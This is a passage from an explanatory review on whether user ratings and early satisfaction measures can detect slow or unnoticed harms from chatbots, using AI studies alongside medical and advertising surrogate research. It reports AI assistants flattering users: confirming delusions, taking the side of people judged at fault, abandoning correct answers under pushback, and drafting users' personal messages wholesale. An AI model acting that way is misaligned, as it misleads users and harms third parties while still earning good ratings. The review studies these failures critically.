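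A company could also start following people before general release. Mitchell and colleagues describe experiments of three to 12 weeks in which researchers control how the chatbot behaves. Running one on volunteers would expose far fewer people, but it would still miss harms that are too rare or too slow for the experiment to detect. Some people will suffer those harms whether or not anyone follows them, and follow-up can at most shorten the time before somebody finds out. That is a strong argument for following people after release, but it doesn't excuse a developer from running the tests it can run beforehand.

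### Five points in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence on five points would go a long way towards settling it.

**Whether users notice.** Reading users better can reveal harm only if the people harmed show it, whether in their ratings, in their mood or by leaving. Sheahan reports that some of the failures her method found seemed imperceptible to users, which suggests that mood can reveal more than ratings do. The method is less dependable when the victim is someone other than the user. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan calls finding this conversation "a fortunate catch" because the search picked it up only through the message's description of the user's own distress, and would have missed a similar message that expressed none.

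**Whether early measures track later outcomes.** Facebook's experiment supports both sides. Activity eventually revealed the problem, but anyone who stopped measuring after a month would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and platforms typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before launch. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) tries to choose early signals more carefully by requiring each one to correlate with later return, be available during or soon after a session, and remain predictive after researchers control for related signals. Several shallow signals failed because their link with later engagement reversed once the researchers controlled for how much content people had seen. A signal that meets all three requirements still predicts only whether people come back.

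**Whether training on a signal makes it less reliable.** Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) gives a mathematical version, in which a platform that optimises for engagement can leave its users much worse off than they could have been. It also shows that a sufficiently patient platform can do nearly as well as possible on both engagement and benefit to users, without measuring the benefit, by mixing risky but potentially very valuable recommendations with popular ones. For chatbots, the practical dispute is over how developers should use a better signal. Anderson and colleagues want to train on regret and progress. Sheahan uses worsening mood only to find conversations worth inspecting, and says that OpenAI doesn't treat it as a target. There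 are also too few survey answers to train on, so platforms train on predicted answers instead. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers.

**How much tests can foresee.** Williams and colleagues say that their forecasts apply to the kind of conversations they sampled, and are not evidence about a model that can suddenly do much more than its predecessor. Sheahan, also a main contributor to that work, writes that "unknown unknowns" arise only once models are exposed to the full range of real use. So even at OpenAI, the question is how much tests can foresee. Replaying old conversations will find many of the new harms if most of them come from familiar uses rather than new ones.

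**Whether monitoring can identify causes.** Suppose a company finds that its heaviest users have become lonelier. Li and colleagues point out that the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, that isolated people may have turned to the assistant, or both. Randomly assigning people to different versions of the assistant can separate these explanations. But Mitchell and colleagues note that people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations, and that volunteers may not be typical. Without such a comparison, a company could follow its users for years, find many of them worse off, and still not know what to change.

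## Whether users notice a harm when they rate

To find out whether people notice a harm when they rate, researchers need both the rating and a measure of how the same interaction went that doesn't depend on the rater's opinion. The second measure could be the time a task took, an outsider's judgment of a quarrel, or a record of what the user did afterward. Getting both in one study is hard, and the studies that come closest each have a weakness.

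### Ratings of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) compared ratings with harm in real conversations on Claude.ai, the public site for Anthropic's assistant Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could leave a person *disempowered*, which they define as holding false beliefs about reality, making value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values. Language models read and summarised the conversations to protect users' privacy.

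The team estimated how common the problem is using 1.5 million unrated conversations from one week in December 2025. They also used a sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Of those ratings, 79.8% were positive.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*. A conversation has *reality distortion potential* if Claude might lead the user to a false belief, for example by confirming that a man's colleagues and the police are conspiring to watch him. It has *value judgment distortion potential* if the user hands moral judgments over to Claude, for example by asking whether she is a good person or whether her partner is a narcissist. It has *action distortion potential* if the user hands over decisions or actions that should express the user's own values. Some users asked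 Claude to write every message to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying.

Each kind could be mild, moderate or severe. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counted as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of the December conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% in software development.

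An interaction can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. A doctor could use that position to do harm, but a good one uses it to help. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a break-up message and sends it unchanged may have said exactly what she meant. A transcript rarely contains enough about her values to determine whether she did.

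The team therefore also looked for signs that the harm had happened, which they call *actualized* disempowerment. For reality distortion, they looked for users who had come to believe something false and, in many cases, acted on it. Some users ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. For action distortion, they looked for users who expressed regret and connected it to Claude's influence. People had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then written things like "it wasn't me". In the December data, 0.048% of conversations showed actualized reality distortion and 0.018% showed actualized action distortion. The true rates are probably higher, since a person who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

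In the rated sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than the baseline. So did conversations in which the user had adopted a false belief. Users rated conversations substantially below the baseline when their actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, and they often expressed regret in those conversations.

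This split is the paper's most useful result. Both groups had been harmed, as far as the classifier could tell, but only one group knew it. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs still believed them, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied. Ratings seem to have reflected only the harm that users recognised.

### Other explanations for the split

The low ratings after regretted actions are less informative than they look, because the classifier was instructed to count an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret and connected it to Claude. Someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up, so we would have expected low ratings from these users anyway.

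A similar problem affects the false beliefs. Some of the remarks used to identify a belief as adopted also expressed thanks, such as "you've opened my eyes". A person who is equally misled but says nothing would be harder for the classifier to find, and might also be less likely to give a thumbs up.

People also choose whether to rate. Suppose that Claude validates a false belief in 10,000 conversations, and that half the users are pleased and half are uneasy. If 2% of the pleased users click thumbs up and 0.5% of the uneasy ones click thumbs down, the developer receives 100 positive ratings and 25 negative ones. The ratings are then 80% positive, almost exactly the baseline, although only half the users were pleased. Ordinary conversations have the same problem, so this would distort the comparison only if uneasy users were especially unlikely to rate the conversations that the classifier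 flagged. They may be, because someone who begins to doubt an assistant's theory about his neighbours can just close the window, whereas someone whose code doesn't run has an obvious fault to report. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so a difference between programmers and people seeking advice can't be the whole explanation.

Timing could also account for some of the gap. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. If all the flagged conversations had taken place between June and October 2025, when about 83% of all ratings were positive, their share of positive ratings would have been three points above the overall average even if disempowerment didn't affect how users rated them. Sharma and colleagues describe a check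 by subject but not one by month. Timing can't explain the low ratings for regretted actions, since it would have raised those too.

The summaries of severe cases typically describe dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike a conversation tend to leave early. A long conversation might therefore also get a good rating because only satisfied users stay that long, whatever Claude tells them.

The judgment that a harm occurred may also be wrong. The classifier was itself a version of Claude. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade, but there are only four levels, and the comparison with ratings depends on the line between mild and moderate, so an error of one level can put a conversation on the wrong side of that line. The classifier also had only the transcript. When Claude told a user that her partner was abusive, the classifier could detect that Claude had sounded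 too certain, but it could not determine whether the partner was in fact abusive.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at whether subjects became more popular in months when conversations about them had more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that users want such conversations. Over the year, both personal subjects and disempowerment potential within them became more common, and two quantities that both rise will correlate whatever the cause. Sharma and colleagues also note that if assistants became more disempowering in general, and users disliked this everywhere but minded it least in personal subjects, those subjects would still make up a growing share of conversations.

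Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. A man who believes he is under surveillance might have given a thumbs up to any patient, attentive answer, including one that gently questioned his belief. Without that comparison, the data can't show that people prefer to be misled.

But a developer who relies on ratings can miss a harm even if people don't prefer it, as long as the people harmed don't give low ratings. More than 79.8% of the ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs were positive, so a developer who inspected only the thumbs-down conversations would have missed about four out of five of these cases. Sheahan's method at OpenAI, which looks for conversations where the user's mood gets worse, would probably find many of the people who regretted a message, but it would be less likely to find someone who is happy because they think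 they have uncovered a conspiracy.

### What a preference model rewarded

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering responses. The model had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, not just to predict whether users would give a thumbs up or thumbs down. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opportunity for a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one.

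For each of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses, and a language model graded whether each one supported disempowerment. The team then used *best-of-N sampling*, which keeps whichever of N responses the preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the choice, so the share of disempowering responses would rise with N if the model favored them and fall if it penalized them.

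The share of disempowering responses neither rose nor fell much. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but it also means that the preference model wasn't protecting users, since it sometimes selected a disempowering response when a better one was available.

One example shows how much the judgment of a response depends on the grader. A user has a report due at 5pm, hasn't eaten by 1pm, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The first response tells the user to eat something at once, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The second gives the same basic advice but adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds doable. The grader counted the first response as supporting disempowerment, but the preference model scored it higher, at 0.838 compared with −0.139 for the second. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the first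 response about 73% of the time.

Being told to have lunch seems harmless, and many people would say the first response answers the request better. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes treated responses with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase like "you know best". So part of the preference for disempowerment measured in this test may be a preference for clear instructions.

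### Advice about personal conflicts

An experiment can supply the comparison missing from the Claude data by randomly giving people different replies to the same kind of problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on advice about quarrels.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. On average, the models' responses told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these posts. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top Reddit comment said visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's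 response called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they had written one of four such posts. Each then read an AI reply saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

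People who talked to the agreeable version in the second experiment rated its answers about half a point higher in quality on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But they were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour. These last two effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where conviction rose by two points and willingness to make amends fell by about one and a half. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single interaction reduced people's willingness to make amends.

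The participants' written comments help explain why their ratings didn't reveal the problem. They described the agreeable assistant as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, so those who received one-sided advice didn't seem to realise it was one-sided. The researchers also found that the agreeable assistant mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. A missing perspective is harder for users to notice than a sentence that seems wrong.

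The first experiment gives the strongest grounds for calling this a harm, because outsiders had read the same story and judged that the writer was at fault. In the second, nobody judged the participants' own conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. If a participant had done nothing wrong, being less willing to apologise may have been reasonable. The study also asked people straight after the chat what they would do, and didn't check whether they later apologised. The other person in the quarrel, who had the most to lose, could not rate the advice.

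The comparison also included no neutral assistant. One assistant took the user's side and the other took the opposite side, so the gap in ratings might mean that people reward flattery, or that they punish an assistant that insists they behaved immorally. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will keep gaining in ratings. But if they mainly punish criticism, ratings may stop rising once a model is agreeable enough, and developers could not then use them to distinguish a moderately sycophantic model from an extreme one.

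### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The *baseline* persona had no special instructions, so it served as the ordinary version that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They told the *objective* persona to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the *soft-sycophantic* one to lead with agreement and raise concerns gently, and the *hard-sycophantic* one never to say that the user was wrong.

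All four scored between 53% and 54% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge, but they differed when a user pushed back. The researchers tested this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. They repeatedly challenged the model's answer as a user who favoured a different one, and recorded whether the final answer was correct.

The researchers then ran two studies with real users. In the first, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and rated the assistant. In the second, 198 other people each wrote two emails, received feedback from the assistant and revised their drafts. A language model scored the drafts from 0 to 5.

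| Persona | Correct after pushback | Satisfaction compared with objective (5-point scale) | Discussions in which the user's opinion changed | Average gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 38.9% | 0.24 |

People were less satisfied with the objective persona than with any of the others and found it less respectful. They also trusted it less than the baseline. But the baseline's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic persona, even though the hard-sycophantic one gave up almost every correct answer under pressure.

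This fits the idea that users punish disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. That would also explain Cheng and colleagues' result without assuming that people wanted more praise than ordinary assistants already give. But the tasks were different, and the baseline was fairly sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, where 50% would be neutral. Perhaps people reward flattery, but only up to a level ordinary assistants have already reached. Either way, ratings would be a poor way to notice that an agreeable model had become worse.

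Naveed and Fain do not claim that people preferred wrong answers. The benchmark questions had correct answers, but the users were discussing matters of opinion, so many of them may never have seen the assistant abandon a fact. The objective persona also had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy.

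Users rated the personas differently, but their results with each were not detectably different. Opinions changed about as often with each persona, and the final emails were of similar quality. The objective persona led people to add more to their drafts, an average of 15 words compared with seven for the soft-sycophantic one, but the longer emails didn't score detectably better. One could read this as reassuring, since the personas people liked more did no measurable damage to their writing.

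The emails are a limited test of that, however. Nearly two-thirds of the writers described their English as advanced, and complaining about the wrong headphones doesn't call for much expert criticism. The estimates were also imprecise: compared with the baseline, the objective persona's effect on the final score could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.18. The average gain from first draft to final draft was only 0.30, so the study can't rule out a difference half that size. It also can't show whether the people who were happiest with their assistant wrote the better emails, because the satisfaction ratings and the emails came from different groups.

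One result suggests that the objective persona affected how people thought. They became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, although this difference became less certain after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Losing confidence in a poorly supported opinion can be a benefit, but it isn't pleasant, which could be one reason people were less satisfied.

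### Developers who felt faster

In the studies of advice and opinion, it is often debatable whether a harm occurred, but the time a task takes is easier to measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit AI tools.

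Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated a reduction of 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

These developers had good reason to notice the lost time, since they were experts, they knew the projects well, and the time was their own. They had also done some tasks with AI and some without, which few ordinary users do systematically. Even so, their experience barely changed their minds, probably because no developer does the same task twice, so nobody can feel how long it would have taken the other way. Random assignment let the researchers compare average times with and without AI.

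The trial was small, and the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well over a year out of date, so the 19% slowdown isn't a reliable estimate for current tools. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is more relevant here, because it shows how well people can judge a tool's effect on them, and a better tool doesn't necessarily improve that.

METR asked the developers about time, not satisfaction, and someone might reasonably prefer a slower way of working because it is less tiring. But a company that found a thumbs up too vague might well ask users something more precise, such as whether the assistant had saved them time. These developers answered almost exactly that question, and on average they were wrong about whether it had sped them up or slowed them down.

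## When an early measure can stand in for a later outcome

Users might be slightly less satisfied with a system that harms them in ways they don't notice. If so, a company could use satisfaction as a surrogate for how people fare later, even if nobody could say what was wrong. Medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades because waiting to see which patients survive often takes too long. In one trial of heart drugs, a plausible surrogate failed badly.

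### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. People with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, and they hoped this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in June 1987, tested whether it did.

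Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry, lists 27 participating clinical centres. Before the trial itself, doctors openly tried the drugs on each patient. Only patients who responded were then randomly given a drug or a placebo, without knowing which. So the people who received a drug in the trial itself were those in whom it had already improved the surrogate.

According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the treated patients would have died, so the drugs probably caused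 around 37 deaths. Treated patients were 3.6 times as likely as those on placebo to die from an irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

The researchers stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. They kept testing a third, moricizine, and changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped testing moricizine early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

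A study that counted only extra beats would have correctly found that the drugs reduced them, but that result would have been misleading about whether the drugs helped patients. Enrolling ten times as many patients would not have fixed this. The trial doesn't show that the drugs are harmful for every patient, though. The review argues that doctors later went too far when they applied the trial's results to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence.

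### Prentice's criterion

Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), published the same month the researchers stopped the two drugs. Under his definition, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. Some of his colleagues had described a surrogate as a convenient measure that correlates well enough with the outcome.

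For this to work, the outcome must not depend on the treatment once we know the surrogate. With *W* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the outcome, the criterion is

P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

Prentice wrote this condition for death rates over time, as λ(*t*; *S*(*t*), *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*(*t*)), where *x* is the treatment, *S*(*t*) is the history of the surrogate up to time *t*, and λ is the death rate at that time. Patients with the same surrogate history must face the same risk of death, whichever treatment they received. Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome. A correlation between surrogate and outcome is enough for this second requirement but not for the first.

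The heart drugs failed the first requirement. If a patient's risk had depended only on the number of extra beats, and fewer beats had never meant a higher risk, suppressing them could not have increased deaths. The drugs must have affected survival in some other way that counting extra beats did not reveal.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers would like to compare screening programmes by counting advanced cancers, because these appear sooner than deaths. Their definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first condition makes the second harder to meet.

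A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but it would be a poor one for a cholesterol drug, which could prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often anyone would find a surrogate that met his definition. He cited a large trial that produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but apparently not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

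### Happier users who end up worse off

A company could measure satisfaction accurately, show that satisfied users do better in life, and still release a version that harms users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *surrogate paradox* for when a short-term surrogate predicts the wrong direction for the long-term effect.

Suppose that a chatbot company could measure its users' welfare a year later, and that the true relationship was

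welfare = 0.5 × satisfaction − 0.8 × *W*,

where *W* is 1 for people on the new version and 0 for people on the old one. The 0.8 represents a harm that users don't take into account when they rate, such as the loss of a skill. Suppose also that the new version raises everyone's satisfaction by one point.

| User | Satisfaction with old version | Welfare with old version | Satisfaction with new version | Welfare with new version |
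|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Ben | 6 | 3.0 | 7 | 2.7 |
| Chloe | 7 | 3.5 | 8 | 3.2 |

Within each version, more satisfied users have higher welfare. But the new version changes each user's welfare by 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3, so all three are worse off even though they are more satisfied with the product.

An analyst with data only on the old version would find that each extra point of satisfaction goes with 0.5 more welfare and forecast a welfare gain of 0.5 from the new version. Data on a million more users of the old version would make this forecast more precise but just as wrong, because none of them would have experienced the harm.

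Pooling the two versions wouldn't necessarily expose the problem either, since the correlation between satisfaction and welfare across the six results in the table is still 0.62. The analyst has to compare people who are equally satisfied with different versions. At a satisfaction of 7, welfare is 3.5 with the old version and 2.7 with the new one. Prentice's criterion requires this gap to be zero, but checking that requires measuring welfare under both versions, a slow process that the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

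Unnoticed harm doesn't always turn a predicted gain into a loss. If the harm were 0.4 instead of 0.8, welfare would rise by 0.1, and the forecast would be much too optimistic but would still lead to the right decision about whether to release.

A surrogate can also mislead when the new version does no separate harm. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of free time, which leads people to use an app heavily this week and makes them likely to still be using it months from now. If the company sends more notifications, people may open the app more often this week without having any more free time. Two people may be equally active, one because she has free evenings and the other because she gets more notifications, and we would expect the first to stay longer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that a hidden common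 cause can break Prentice's criterion in this way even if the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measures.

### Forecasting nine years of employment from 18 months

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one forecast of the long-term outcome. The method needs two datasets about different people. In the *experimental sample*, researchers know who received the treatment and have the early measures, but the long-term outcome hasn't happened yet. In the *observational sample*, usually drawn from historical records, they have both the early measures and the long-term outcome but may not know who was treated.

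Suppose a school system wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils graduate. Its researchers first use old records to estimate how mathematics and reading scores predict graduation, accounting for what they know about pupils beforehand. They then use this relationship to predict the chance of graduating for every pupil in the class-size experiment. Finally, they subtract the average prediction for ordinary classes from the average for small classes to estimate the long-term effect.

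If *X* stands for the pupils' earlier characteristics, the prediction is

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

which Athey and colleagues call the *surrogate index*. In the simplest case, researchers just multiply the gain on each test by that test's weight in the prediction. If small classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and each point goes with a rise in graduation of 0.5 and 1 percentage points respectively, the forecast is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

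The forecast equals the true effect under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that the treated and untreated people in the experiment were otherwise comparable, which random assignment ensures. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion applied to all the early measures together. *Comparability* means that people with the same early measures and background have the same range of outcomes in both samples. The historical records must also include people like those in the experiment, with similar early results. Researchers who have only these two samples can't test the assumptions, because they never see the treatment and the outcome for the same person.

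Using several early measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues imagine a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If its past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A new clickbait advertisement could attract many clicks but sell nothing, so the company would predict too many purchases. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second measure would probably reduce this error, because people misled by clickbait tend to leave quickly.

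Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had followed participants in a randomised trial for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to estimate that figure from the early results alone. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted employment over the full nine years.

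| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Forecast from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The Riverside programme encouraged people to take any job they could find, and its effect was large at first and then faded. Assuming that the effect seen in the first 18 months would continue would have given an estimate almost twice the true effect. The index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years before the last results were available. For earnings, the forecast from the first six quarters was $239 a quarter, and the actual figure was $249.

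This is an impressive result, but Athey and colleagues could see that six quarters were enough because they already had the long-term estimate. A researcher who stopped after three quarters would have forecast 4.2 points with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% interval would have been about 3.4 to 5.0, which excludes the eventual estimate of 6.4. The standard error covers only sampling error, so it did not reflect the part of the programme's effect that the early measures were still missing.

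The full data also let Athey and colleagues test the assumptions. Once they accounted for six quarters of early measures, they found no clear remaining effect of treatment, as surrogacy requires. But comparability failed, because people in Riverside later worked about one percentage point less than people elsewhere with the same early record, a gap too large to put down to chance. The true effect could lie anywhere from −7.6 to 19.4 points if we drop only the comparability assumption, or from −18.6 to 12.4 if we drop only surrogacy. Both ranges include zero, so the early data can't establish that the programme helped unless both assumptions hold.

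The choice of surrogates also made the task easier than it would be for a chatbot company. Employment in the first six quarters is an early measurement of the outcome itself and makes up a sixth of the 36-quarter average, whereas satisfaction with a chatbot is not part of a person's skills, relationships or health.

### How often early results mislead online platforms

Companies that run websites and apps routinely use early measures as surrogates for later outcomes, because their experiments typically last three days to three months. Sigerson and colleagues gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities to discuss how well this works. Most of them thought long-term effects rarely go in the opposite direction from short-term ones. They also suspected published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals are more interesting. Microsoft once looked for an experiment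 in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares early forecasts at Netflix with the results after two months. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but most tests showed no significant change on either measure, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The two-month results supported 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the forecast, and the forecast identified 65% of the changes that those results supported. This accuracy is useful to a company that runs many tests and can tolerate some mistakes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index from the second month onwards matched the effect on 18-month revenue.

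These results are good evidence that early business measures often predict later ones, but much weaker evidence about whether users benefit. The exceptions are also worrying for chatbots, because the workshop's experts thought reversals were more common when a company changes the quality of what it shows people. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, people put more effort into rewording their queries, which could have been mistaken for enthusiasm in the first few days. They then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

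No one knows the true rate of reversals, either. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce and that the long experiments companies do run aren't typical. Teams tend to end a test early if the change looks very good or very bad. A change that looks harmless for two weeks but does damage over a year would normally be released to everyone before the year was over, leaving no comparison group for detecting the damage.

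### How Google measured people learning to ignore advertisements

Google has shown that a company can measure a delayed effect and act on it. People who keep seeing poor advertisements in search results learn to ignore them, while good advertisements teach people to pay attention. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call these effects "ads blindness" and "sightedness" in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

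Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google shows more advertisements and total clicks rise by 10% on the first day. If people then gradually become 15% less likely to click on each advertisement, total clicks settle at 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of their original level, a loss of 6.5%. An experiment that ended in the first week would show a gain from a change that eventually costs Google money.

Running the test for longer isn't enough to measure what users have learned, because the immediate effect of extra advertisements can vary with the season or with other updates to the system, and even small variations can hide the learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to remove these variations with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

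Their simplest solution was a *post-period*. One group saw the new advertisements for months while another saw the old ones, and then Google showed both groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. But Google had to wait until the treatment was over to get any results.

Google added a second experiment to track the learning over time. It identified users by *cookies*, small files that let a website recognise a browser. One group saw the new advertisements every day. Each day Google also drew a fresh random group from a large pool of users who almost always saw the old advertisements, and showed them the new ones for that day only. Both groups therefore saw the same kind of page each day but had different histories. If the long-exposed group clicked 9% of the time and the fresh group 10%, the difference of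 one percentage point was due to learned behaviour.

In studies of 10 changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

*L*(*t*) = *L*\* × (1 − e^(−*kt*)).

*L*(*t*) is the change in willingness to click after time *t*, and *L*\* is the level at which it settles. The speed of learning, *k*, was about the same in all 10 studies. Knowing *k* lets us estimate *L*\* from an early measurement. If half of the learning happens in the first month, a 3% fall after a month implies an eventual fall of about 6%.

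Google used the results to build a model that predicts long-term reactions from the quality of the advertisements, and it uses those predictions to help judge new experiments. In 2011 it changed how it ranked advertisements to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. Over two years it also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

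Hohnhold and colleagues had few studies to build the model from, because each took about three months. The model worked for changes in the number and ranking of advertisements, but they found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

Google also had advantages that a chatbot company may lack. It automatically recorded the later outcome, whether users clicked on advertisements, and it lost money when users began to ignore them. A company whose users slowly lose a skill might never see the loss and might even profit from it. Such a company could still use the same experimental design. For example, the mathematics tutor's developer could give one group of pupils the existing version and another group a new version for three months, then give both groups the same version for a week. If pupils who had used the new version then needed more help with the same exercises,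 that would suggest they had learned less, and the company would not have to wait for examination marks to find out.

### Whether satisfaction could be a valid surrogate

Satisfaction meets Prentice's criterion only if equally satisfied users have the same prospects whichever version they use. Any effect of a new version on people's lives would therefore have to show up in their satisfaction. The high ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs are a reason to doubt this, and so is any harm to people other than the user.

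The company would also need to know how much a one-point rise in satisfaction changes users' welfare. To estimate this, it would have to measure welfare for at least some users over some months and control for factors such as good health or a happy home, which may make people both easier to please and more likely to do well.

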